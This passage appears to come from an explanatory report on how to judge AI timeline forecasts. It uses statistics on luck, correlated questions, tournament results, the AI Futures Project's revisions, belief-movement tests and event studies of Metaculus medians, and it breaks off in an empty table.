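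Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland disagrees in this way with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, so a long run of accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle their argument.

### How much one good year can prove

Suppose a forecaster's average Brier score over 20 AI questions is 0.05 better than her rival's, and the difference between them varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves an average, is

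$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.034$$

Her lead is about 1.5 standard errors. If the two were equally skilled, she would still get a lead this large about 7% of the time.

That assumes the questions are independent, and AI questions rarely are. If correlation makes the 20 questions only as informative as five independent ones, the standard error doubles to 0.067. Her lead is then about 0.75 standard errors, and a lead at least that large would occur by luck alone almost a quarter of the time.

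More questions of the same kind would barely help. If the correlation between questions is about 0.16, the formula for questions with shared causes makes 20 of them as informative as five independent ones, and a thousand only as informative as about six. She would need 36 independent questions for a lead of 0.05 to reach two standard errors. To get them, she has to forecast things with different causes, which in practice takes several years.

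The problem gets worse when people notice a forecaster because she did well. Among 400 equally skilled entrants, luck alone would put about 27 at least 1.5 standard errors ahead of the average, and the winner would typically be about three standard errors ahead. With 20 independent questions, three standard errors is a lead of 0.10, twice as large as in the first example.

Real entrants do differ in skill, so a winner is probably better than average. A rough way to estimate how much better is to multiply the lead by

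$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{skill}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{skill}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{luck}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{skill}}$ is the spread of true skill among the entrants and $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ is the standard error. If true skill has a spread of 0.02, the fraction is about a quarter, and a winner who is 0.10 ahead has a true lead of around 0.026. If the questions are worth only five independent ones, the fraction falls to about 8%.

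The 2025 survey had ten usable questions, all about the same year, so its ranks deserve at least this much scepticism. The best remedy is to choose the forecasters first and then wait for new results. AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, and someone who is no better than the others has only a 10% chance of finishing in the top tenth. If several of the people who did well in 2025 finish there in 2026, luck will be a much less plausible explanation.

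### The 2022 tournament

Comparing groups avoids some of this, because nobody picked the members for their luck on the questions being scored. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four months they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their arguments. The tournament rewarded accuracy and explanations that made other people more accurate. Forecasting stopped on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

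In a 2023 summary written with the institute, Hadshar gives the superforecasters' and experts' AI timelines. The superforecasters' median date for a single system passing four tests was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The tests were similar to those in Metaculus's "general" question, but with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. Superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and experts gave about a 45% chance.

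These numbers are less reliable than they look. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the first question, and only five of the experts who answered the Bostrom question specialised in AI. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance, even though the date was 20 years later. That survey used a stricter definition, under which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree, and it did not reward accuracy.

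By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and that both groups easily beat members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple trend line.

The experts' advantage on the four AI results was therefore an exception. They gave those results an average probability of 25%, while superforecasters gave them 10%. The climate questions suggest that this advantage may have come from a general tendency to expect fast progress, rather than from a better understanding of AI. On those questions too, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters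 had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Experts may simply tend to be optimistic about progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Four AI results and two climate results are too few to settle this, but they are a good reason not to treat the experts' AI record as proof of insight.

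The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust, but they found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists gave it 9%.

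### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute has regularly collected forecasts through LEAP, its standing panel, since mid-2025. The panel's experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

The panel's AGI date of 2050 is conditional, though people often quote it without the condition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If the panel does agree, the median date is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. For superforecasters, the probability was also 80% and the date was 2047.

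Because of the condition, a forecaster with the median expert's answers would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the forecaster's overall median is around 2057. The forecaster also has to predict what other panellists will agree on, and people may be slow to agree even after a system meets the definition.

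The institute has so far published mainly the panel's forecasts, not scores for their accuracy, and most of the important questions are years from resolving. But the panel has already done badly on one short-range question. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast how long a task, as measured by METR, a model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to what the panel expected by the end of December.

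This is a single result, but it is an underestimate of AI progress like those in the tournament. It also shows how far superforecasters' views have moved since 2022, when their AGI dates were much later than the experts'. On LEAP, their dates are slightly earlier than the experts', and they expect METR's measure to reach eight hours in 2028, while the experts expect 2030.

### Inside knowledge, money and worry

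People who work on AI see results before everyone else does. In early December 2024, someone inside OpenAI could have known that the best FrontierMath score was far above the 2% that outsiders were still using as their starting point. That would have been a large advantage on a one-year question, but it lasted only until OpenAI announced o3's result. A few weeks' notice helps much less in forecasting AGI many years ahead.

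Insiders may also have money or status at stake. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. A company raising money benefits if investors believe such a forecast. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, and Anthropic deserves credit for giving a date. But the forecast is hard to grade because the company didn't specify a test for matching a Nobel Prize winner.

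*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first working paper, reports that panellists expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies had claimed. However, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes no systematic differences between panellists from industry and those from computer science, economics or policy. Working in the industry alone therefore doesn't seem to produce very early dates. Company leaders may exaggerate, or they may know things the panellists don't. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, which would at least remove the financial motive to exaggerate.

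Outsiders can also go wrong by overthinking companies' motives. Many respondents to the 2025 survey thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because strong hacking skills would attract scrutiny. This was one reason they forecast 62% when the result was 82%.

Forecasters can be independent of AI companies and still be drawn from people who were already worried about AI. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that itself encourages people to work on AI risk, describes a similar problem on Metaculus, whose forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI.

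Worry about AI may explain why the respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's top problem, about three times the true figure, since people who think about AI a lot can easily overestimate how much everyone else does. But the same respondents predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn, so they didn't overestimate everything about AI. The AI Futures Project's staff did particularly well on the public concern question, though they are more worried than most.

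Self-selection into AI risk work matters more when judging agreement between forecasters than when judging one person's accuracy. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has a strong reason to move into the field, while someone who expects it in 2070 will probably do something else. If ten researchers at AI safety organisations all give dates around 2030, part of that agreement comes from who chose to work there, so their forecasts are not ten independent opinions.

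## Interpreting a change in an expert's timeline

Forecasters revise their AI timelines far more often than their forecasts resolve. A forecaster may move a date earlier because AI progress has sped up, but also because they have changed the model that turns data into a date, or the definition of the milestone. Sometimes the date moves only because another year has passed without AGI.

The AI Futures Project is a good case for telling these apart because it publishes its reasons along with its dates. The table shows the median dates its two lead forecasters had published by August 2026. The group defines AGI as TED-AI.

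| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### Comparing like with like

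Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the writers kept the scenario in 2027 after Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, because 2027 was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year tends to come before the median when a forecaster gives some probability to much later dates.

Several newspapers later missed this difference. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old most likely year with the output of the new model. The newspapers also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's parameters, which give later dates. Both mistakes made the change look bigger than it was. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that they trusted the group less because of a "4 year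 delay from 2027 to 2031", although neither lead forecaster's median was 2027 when the scenario came out.

The milestone can change too. The group's page on its past forecasts puts Kokotajlo's median at around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022. Most of that change is probably real, but the dates were not all obtained in the same way or for the same milestone. The 2070 date is a guess based on the 30% chance that he gave to 2040 on Metaculus. The 2030 date referred to a "point of no return", and one of the 2027 dates, from 2023, referred to the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

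### A new model with little new data

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with one that put full coding automation about three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the change mainly to a better treatment of how AI speeds up AI research. The old model assumed large speed-ups even before AI could fully automate coding, which the group came to think was too generous. This correction changed the group's views more than all the new evidence since April had.

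This revision mostly corrected the earlier reasoning. Anyone who had relied on the old model should have moved their own date by years, but people who had never trusted it had little reason to move at all, because recent AI progress had not been very surprising.

Lifland's own forecast moved by less than the model's because he had already allowed for some of the model's error. In April 2025 the old model's forecast for a "superhuman coder" was December 2028, but he published 2030 because he suspected that the model had mistakes. His new median, for an Automated Coder, was mid-2032. A superhuman coder is a slightly harder milestone, so the delay would be a little longer if both forecasts were for the same milestone.

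The clearest way to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new data is to run the old data through the new model. The difference between the date this gives and the old date is due to the model, and the rest of the revision is due to the data. Forecasters rarely publish this intermediate date, but it is the most useful result to ask them for.

### The April 2026 revision, cause by cause

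The AI Futures Project gave three main causes for its April revision:

- **New time-horizon data.** The group switched to version 1.1 of METR's measurements and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- **A faster doubling time.** Kokotajlo had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, and now assumed 4. Lifland moved from 5.5 to 4.5.
- **A lower requirement.** Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks of about three years with 80% success. He cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

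The group didn't publish how many months each cause was worth, but a simplified version of its method gives a rough idea. If the time horizon is $H_0$ now, has to reach $H^*$ and doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour (an invented round number) and a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Wait |
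|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 12.6 | 5.5 | 69 months |
| Faster doubling only | 12.6 | 4 | 50 months |
| Lower requirement only | 11.0 | 5.5 | 60 months |
| Both | 11.0 | 4 | 44 months |

The two changes together shorten the timeline by about 25 months. The faster doubling accounts for 19 of those months if it is counted first and 16 if it is counted second, or roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the total. Raising the starting point from one hour to an hour and a half, as new models might, shortens the timeline by only about two more months.

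These waits are not the group's forecasts, because its model lets the trend accelerate. The last few doublings then take less time, and the required horizon matters less than in the table. This helps explain how Lifland's median could be in the early 2030s even though he requires a horizon of about 125 years. In April his median moved almost two years earlier, and the group lists no change to his requirement, which suggests that the data and the faster doubling were enough to move it that far.

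The three causes also deserve different amounts of trust. METR's measurements are public, and other people can check them. The doubling time is partly a judgement, because the group attributes the change to METR's new version, the new models and its own further analysis of data it already had. The lower requirement is almost entirely a judgement, since nobody has observed an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo may also have counted Opus 4.6 twice. Its long time horizon already supports the faster trend. He had good reason to lower the requirement as well if the model was more useful in practice than its time horizon suggests, but not if he was impressed by the same ability to finish long tasks. A reader who accepts the data but doubts his judgement could keep the three-year requirement, which adds back about six of the 25 months in the simplified calculation.

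### More evidence and a similar date

In the August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as slightly shorter, but the change in Kokotajlo's median cut the remaining wait by about a third. His median moved from mid-2028, then about 22 months away, to November 2027, 15 months away.

The update also changed what the forecasts were about. They now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, while some members had explicitly assumed there would be none. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the change in date, if any, came from the change in definition. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by November 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 20% chance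 of a slowdown that would rule that date out, the overall chance is only 40%.

For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling engineers' speed (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 with a five-month doubling time gives May 2029.

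Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. That seems reasonable, but the methods are not fully independent. They all pass through the same model of AI progress, and he chose the parameters for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although its members tried not to look at the results while choosing. (Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his parameters for it.)

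New evidence can be valuable even if it doesn't change the forecast date. Before August, a reader who thought time horizons were meaningless had good reason to ignore the group's forecasts. To ignore them after August, that reader also had to find a reason to reject the uplift and revenue estimates.

A change in the median also may not show how the rest of the distribution moved. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved two and a half years earlier, and the date by which he gave it a 90% chance of arriving moved from 2085 to 2070. But the date for a 10% chance stayed in mid-2027. Someone preparing for an unusually early arrival would have had almost the same date to prepare for, but eight months less time.

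### Why forecasters shouldn't know which way they will move

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. An important test result is due next month, and she thinks there is an even chance that it will raise her estimate to 50%. If the result disappoints, her estimate has to fall to 10%, because the average of the two has to be 30%:

$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 30\%$$

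If she expected to stay at 30% after a disappointment, her average future estimate would be 40%, so she would have reason to say 40% before the test.

The same reasoning applies to a longer series of news items. A coherent forecaster can expect to change her mind, perhaps by a lot, but the expected rises and falls in her estimate have to cancel out. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a chart of how researchers' predicted dates have changed, ends with its author applying this rule to himself. He writes that he more or less knows which direction his estimate will move next, and that this feeling is a reason to move it now.

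The rule applies to the average change, however, not the most likely one. The forecaster at 30% could expect a 90% chance of falling to 28% and a 10% chance of rising to 48%. Her estimate would then fall slightly in most months, but five small falls in a row would not prove she was biased, because the small chance of a large rise balances the likely small falls.

Readers can also predict how a published forecast will change even when they can't predict how the forecaster's beliefs will change. If METR reports a surprising result a week after one of the AI Futures Project's quarterly updates, readers can guess which way the next published date will move, because the current one doesn't reflect the result. To be coherent, the group's members only need to take the result into account in their own thinking before the next update.

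### Why median dates can drift

This rule doesn't hold for the median date, which is the number that people usually quote. In a simple example, AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already. The median wait $t$ is the time after which there is an even chance that it still hasn't arrived:

$$0.9^t = 0.5, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9} \approx 6.6 \text{ years}$$

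After a year without AGI, the chance is still 10% a year, so the median is still 6.6 years away and the forecast date is one year later than before. The forecaster knows in advance that this will happen every year until AGI arrives.

A forecaster can be coherent even if her median date for AGI keeps moving later. For example, she might start with a 50% chance that AGI arrives within 6.6 years, including a 10% chance that it arrives in the first year. If it arrives that year, the probability that it arrives by the original deadline becomes 100%. If it doesn't, that probability falls to about 44%. The weighted average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.4% = 50%, which matches her starting forecast. Her median seems to move only later because nobody revises a forecast after the event has happened.

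If an expert keeps predicting AGI the same number of years away for a few years, that is very little evidence that the expert was wrong, though people sometimes mock experts for it. The forecaster in the example gave a 59% chance of no AGI in the first five years. The mockery would be fairer after 20 years without AGI, because she gave that only a 12% chance.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can even slip by more than a year per year when the only new evidence is that AGI hasn't arrived. Suppose she doesn't know whether the yearly chance of AGI is 5% or 20%, and considers them equally likely. Her median is six years away. After three years without AGI, the 5% figure is more plausible and her median is 7.4 years away, so the date has slipped by 4.4 years.

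Kokotajlo's AGI median moved back about two and a half years in the nine months after *AI 2027*, which the passage of time alone can't explain. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, nine months without it would have delayed the median by nine months. He had also given very little probability to AGI arriving in 2025, so he learned almost nothing from its absence. His comments in late 2025 suggest that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and the new model then pushed his date back further.

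Evidence of slower progress can also move a median by more than equally strong evidence of faster progress. If a milestone seems less likely to be reached in the next few years, the probability shifts to a long stretch of later dates, when computing power and research staff may grow more slowly. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that its uncertainty should shrink on average as data come in, but could easily grow if timelines lengthened.

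Converting two forecasts into the chance of arrival by one fixed date, such as the end of 2030, makes them easier to compare because it removes the automatic drift of the median. The conversion usually requires the forecaster to publish more than a median, but three percentiles are enough for a rough estimate.

### A test for moving too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a statistical test of whether a forecaster updates coherently. The test compares how much her probability moves with how much her uncertainty falls. A forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be learning something and therefore becoming more certain.

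If her probabilities over time are $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_T$, the two quantities are

$$\text{movement} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2$$

$$\text{fall in uncertainty} = p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)$$

Uncertainty is largest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, the two quantities are equal on average, whatever kind of evidence comes in.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, she goes to 50%, and if the second is tails, she drops to 0%. Her movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125, while her uncertainty falls by only 0.1875, even though she has updated correctly. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% immediately, and her movement is only 0.0625. Each amount occurs half the time, so her average movement is 0.1875.

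Over a year, a hypothetical forecaster gives these probabilities that AGI will arrive by 2030: 30%, 50%, 35%, 55%, 40%. Her movement, the sum of her squared changes, is 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.125. Her uncertainty, the probability multiplied by one minus itself, has risen from 0.21 to 0.24. Four changes of 15 or 20 points that leave her less certain look suspicious, but they are far from proof of a mistake. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent person's movement will exceed about 2.1 at most 5% of the time, and they suspect that the true limit is closer to 1.3. A 20-point change adds only 0.04, so someone who updated every quarter would have to move 20 points each time for about eight years to reach 1.3.

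A single series also can't show that a forecaster moves too little, because some kinds of evidence arrive as a long run of tiny changes. The test requires many questions and works best on forecasters who answer them regularly. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast almost 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to do so on others, so this seems to be a personal trait. Price movements on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to matching the fall in uncertainty.

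The same forecaster can overreact to some news, which produces too much movement, and stubbornly resist other news, which produces too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) uses experiments and market data to show that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An AI forecaster with this habit would shift a little with every new benchmark score but not enough when something important happened. The two errors could cancel out in the test, so a normal result doesn't guarantee good judgement.

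#### The results for Metaculus

In 2023, the critic who had called Metaculus's AI forecasts close to chance also compared movement with uncertainty on the site. The data covered 5,335 questions, 199 of them about AI. They included only the second half of each question's life because early community predictions seemed less reliable.

| Questions | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty | Movement divided by fall |
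|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 0.0238 | 0.0191 | 1.25 |
| AI | 0.0219 | 0.0144 | 1.52 |

On these averages, the community moved about 25% more than it should have on all questions and about 52% more on AI questions. However, the analyst's significance tests did not rule out coherent updating, since the average p-value was 0.43 for all questions and 0.41 for AI, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

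Neither result is strong evidence. The analyst tested each question separately and averaged the p-values, which makes it hard to detect modest excess movement spread over thousands of questions. Many questions asked for a number or a date, and the analyst treated the forecast's position within the allowed range as a probability. Augenblick and Rabin show that movement in an expected value has to be compared with the fall in variance instead. The test would also count a change in who is forecasting as a change of mind.

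Across 1,374 resolved questions, the community's Brier score tended to be worse where its forecast had moved more than its uncertainty had fallen (a correlation of 0.26). The correlation was 0.36 for AI questions, but that is based on 33 questions, and the analyst checked 17 measures, so one apparently significant result could easily be luck. Difficult questions may also cause both erratic forecasts and bad scores. Still, repeated reversals in a community forecast are a reason for some extra caution.

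The test can't be applied to a series of median AGI dates. Using average dates wouldn't solve the problem, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of them could be normal for a coherent forecaster if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. A researcher whose published year goes from 2028 to 2032 and back may be overreacting, but readers can't tell from the years alone.

### When many experts move together

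The FutureSearch chart covers 15 forecasters who had published at least two precise dates. They include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Cotra, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Metaculus community. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wildeford, Metaculus and Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier.

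The unanimous shift on FutureSearch's chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chart leaves out anyone who considered the same news and saw no reason to publish a new date. The chart also rounds the forecasts to four points in time, and FutureSearch admits that its shared definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labour, is a stretch for some of the forecasters included.

The larger problem is that these people are not independent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen work together at the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who is also on the chart. He moved it to the end of 2029 that August, after a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland had shortened his own timeline by three years in mid-2024, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending time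 around people with shorter timelines. FutureSearch isn't neutral either. It appears on its own chart, and FutureSearch (2025) notes that it co-authored the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, although it expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

Experts also look at the same data. FutureSearch explains the three phases by saying that people changed their dates as the leading AI companies did better or worse, and that Anthropic's rapid progress caused the latest shift. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that several famous forecasts of rapid progress rely on METR's time horizons. He argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter tasks. If he is right, those forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

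That doesn't make the extra experts worthless. Each expert's date contains a shared error, from data that everyone uses, and a personal error, from how that expert interprets the data. Averaging the dates of $n$ experts reduces only the personal part:

$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{personal}}^2}{n}}$$

If the error that experts share is typically one year and each expert's own error is typically two (both figures are invented), a single expert will typically be off by 2.2 years and the average of 15 experts by 1.1. The average of a thousand experts would still typically be off by about one year. Asking several experts therefore helps a lot, but after the first dozen or so, a different source of data helps far more than another expert.

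Forecasts depend heavily on personal judgement, even among close colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and see the same evidence, yet their August medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart. When a reader asked why their forecasts weren't converging, Lifland called it "somewhat concerning". Because they share a model and evidence, their agreement that progress had sped up counts mostly as one piece of evidence rather than two.

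The same problem arose in November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) both moved towards shorter timelines after the same METR report on Anthropic. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had redacted most of the reasoning behind one key estimate in the report, so outside experts who relied on that estimate were largely trusting METR's judgement.

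Readers can also count evidence twice, by moving their date earlier after seeing METR's latest results and again when Kokotajlo cites those results in a revision. The second move should reflect only what his interpretation adds.

### Questions to ask about a revision

- **Is the old date the one that the forecaster published at the time?** The April 2026 update gives Lifland's previous median for the Automated Coder as early 2032, but the December post had put it in the middle of that year. The difference is small here, but it adds several months to the size of the revision.
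- **Do both dates use the same milestone, conditions and statistic?** A switch from the most likely year to the median can create a revision on its own.
- **What would the old method have given with the new data?** If the forecaster doesn't say, try changing one assumption at a time, and change them in a different order to see whether the answer depends on it.
- **How much would the date have moved if nothing had happened?** A one-year delay after an uneventful year may contain no news at all.
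- **Which part of the change could an outsider check?** A measured time horizon is easier to verify than a feeling that a new model is impressive.
- **Did the whole distribution move?** The 10% date matters more than the median to someone preparing for an early arrival.
- **Who else moved, and what had they read?** Look for someone who reached a similar conclusion from different data, or who saw the same data and didn't move.
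- **What result would have moved the date the other way?** A forecaster who expected good news to bring the date forward should be able to name the bad news that would have pushed it back.

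## Measuring how quickly forecasts respond to new models

Named forecasters usually explain their revisions, but a crowd's median forecast moves without explanation, so timing is the best clue to the cause. Economists use a similar method, called an event study, to compare share prices just before and just after an announcement. The same method can test a claim by Sarma and colleagues that forecasting platforms often update rapidly after major AI releases.

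### The event window

1. Choose the releases before looking at the forecasts. Anyone who starts from the big moves and looks for a release nearby will always find one.
2. Fix the date when the public learned what the model could do. This may be the date of a preview or a leak rather than the launch.
3. Write down the forecast from the day before, then after one day, one week, one month and three months.
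4. Measure the forecast's changes over periods of the same lengths with no major release. This is its ordinary movement.
5. If the platform publishes quartiles, convert each forecast into the chance of arrival by a fixed date, because a median date tends to drift later when nothing happens.

A reader can do most of this measurement by hand, because the chart on a Metaculus question page can show the last day, week or two months, or the question's whole history.

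The comparison with ordinary movement is a simple ratio. If $\Delta$ is the change after a release, and $\bar{\Delta}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the ordinary changes over the same length of time, then

$$z = \frac{\Delta - \bar{\Delta}}{s}$$

In the invented example below, the median typically moves about half a month each day in a random direction, so its typical net change grows with the square root of time.

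| Time after release | Median has moved earlier by | Ordinary movement ($s$) | Size of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 month | 0.5 months | 2.0 |
| 1 week | 4 months | 1.3 months | 3.0 |
| 1 month | 5 months | 2.7 months | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 5 months | 4.8 months | 1.0 |

Four-fifths of the move came in the first week, so this crowd responded quickly. The response is clearest at one week, because by three months it is no larger than the changes that happen anyway. The later readings are still needed to see whether the move lasted. Averaging over many releases makes a small response easier to detect.

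### Leaks, clusters and late evaluations

News about a model often arrives before its release date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Staff could see what those models did long before the public could. If people leak or hint at results, a forecast may move before the launch and barely change on the day, so it helps to start recording forecasts a month before the release.

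Releases also come in clusters. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 less than a week later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. Because their one-month windows overlap, dividing a change in forecasts among the three models would be guesswork, and it is better to treat the cluster as one event.

Evaluations raise a different problem because they can appear weeks after a model's launch. METR's result for Opus 4.5 took about four weeks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured, but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. A forecaster who waited for that result would look slow if response time were measured from the launch but quick if it were measured from the evaluation, so the two dates need separate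 measurement windows.

New participants can also move the median, and on Metaculus the effect can be very large. The number of forecasters on the "general AI system" question rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 in August. If none of the existing forecasters had updated in that time, Metaculus's published weighting formula would have given the 242 newcomers about 95% of the total weight. Some existing forecasters surely did update, so the true share was lower. Still, a record of the median should always include the number of forecasters.

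### The Metaculus dates from 2025 to 2026

Archived copies of Metaculus pages give a rough history of the "general" question. The second-to-last column is approximate because it is based on the assumption that the crowd spread its probability evenly between each quartile and the median.

| Date of copy | Median | Quartiles | Years away | Chance by end of 2030 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
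| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5.1 | 52% | 1,499 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 6.9 | 42% | 1,741 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | – | 7.6 | – | About 1,800 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | – | 7.1 | – | About 1,800 |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | 6.7 | 36% | About 1,900 |
| 26 July 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 4.3 | 51% | About 1,900 |

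An archive records when it saved a page, but the text may be much older. The copies of the Metaculus listing saved on 26 July and 26 October are identical, including the number of comments on each question. They are almost certainly the same old snapshot saved twice, so the October copy is not evidence that the forecast did not change for three months.

Counts of forecasters and comments help to detect out-of-date copies. The "general" question had 650 comments in the February 2026 copy (in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*), 654 in the Metaculus copy from June and 670 in the July copy. Either discussion suddenly picked up in early summer, or the June copy was already out of date when somebody saved it. The forecast's fall from February 2033 to November 2030 could therefore have taken five weeks or nearly five months.

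An undated copy on Longterm Wiki gives some idea of how much the median ordinarily moves. It has the same 650 comments as the February copy but a median of August 2032, eight months earlier, so the median can evidently move that far without anyone adding a comment. The later fall of 27 months is more than three times as large, so it probably reflects more than ordinary movement.

The changes look smaller when measured as the chance of arrival by a fixed date. In February 2025, the crowd gave AGI about a 52% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. That probability was 36% in the June 2026 copy and 51% in the July copy, almost the same as 17 months earlier.

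The "weakly general" question has a longer record.

| Date | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
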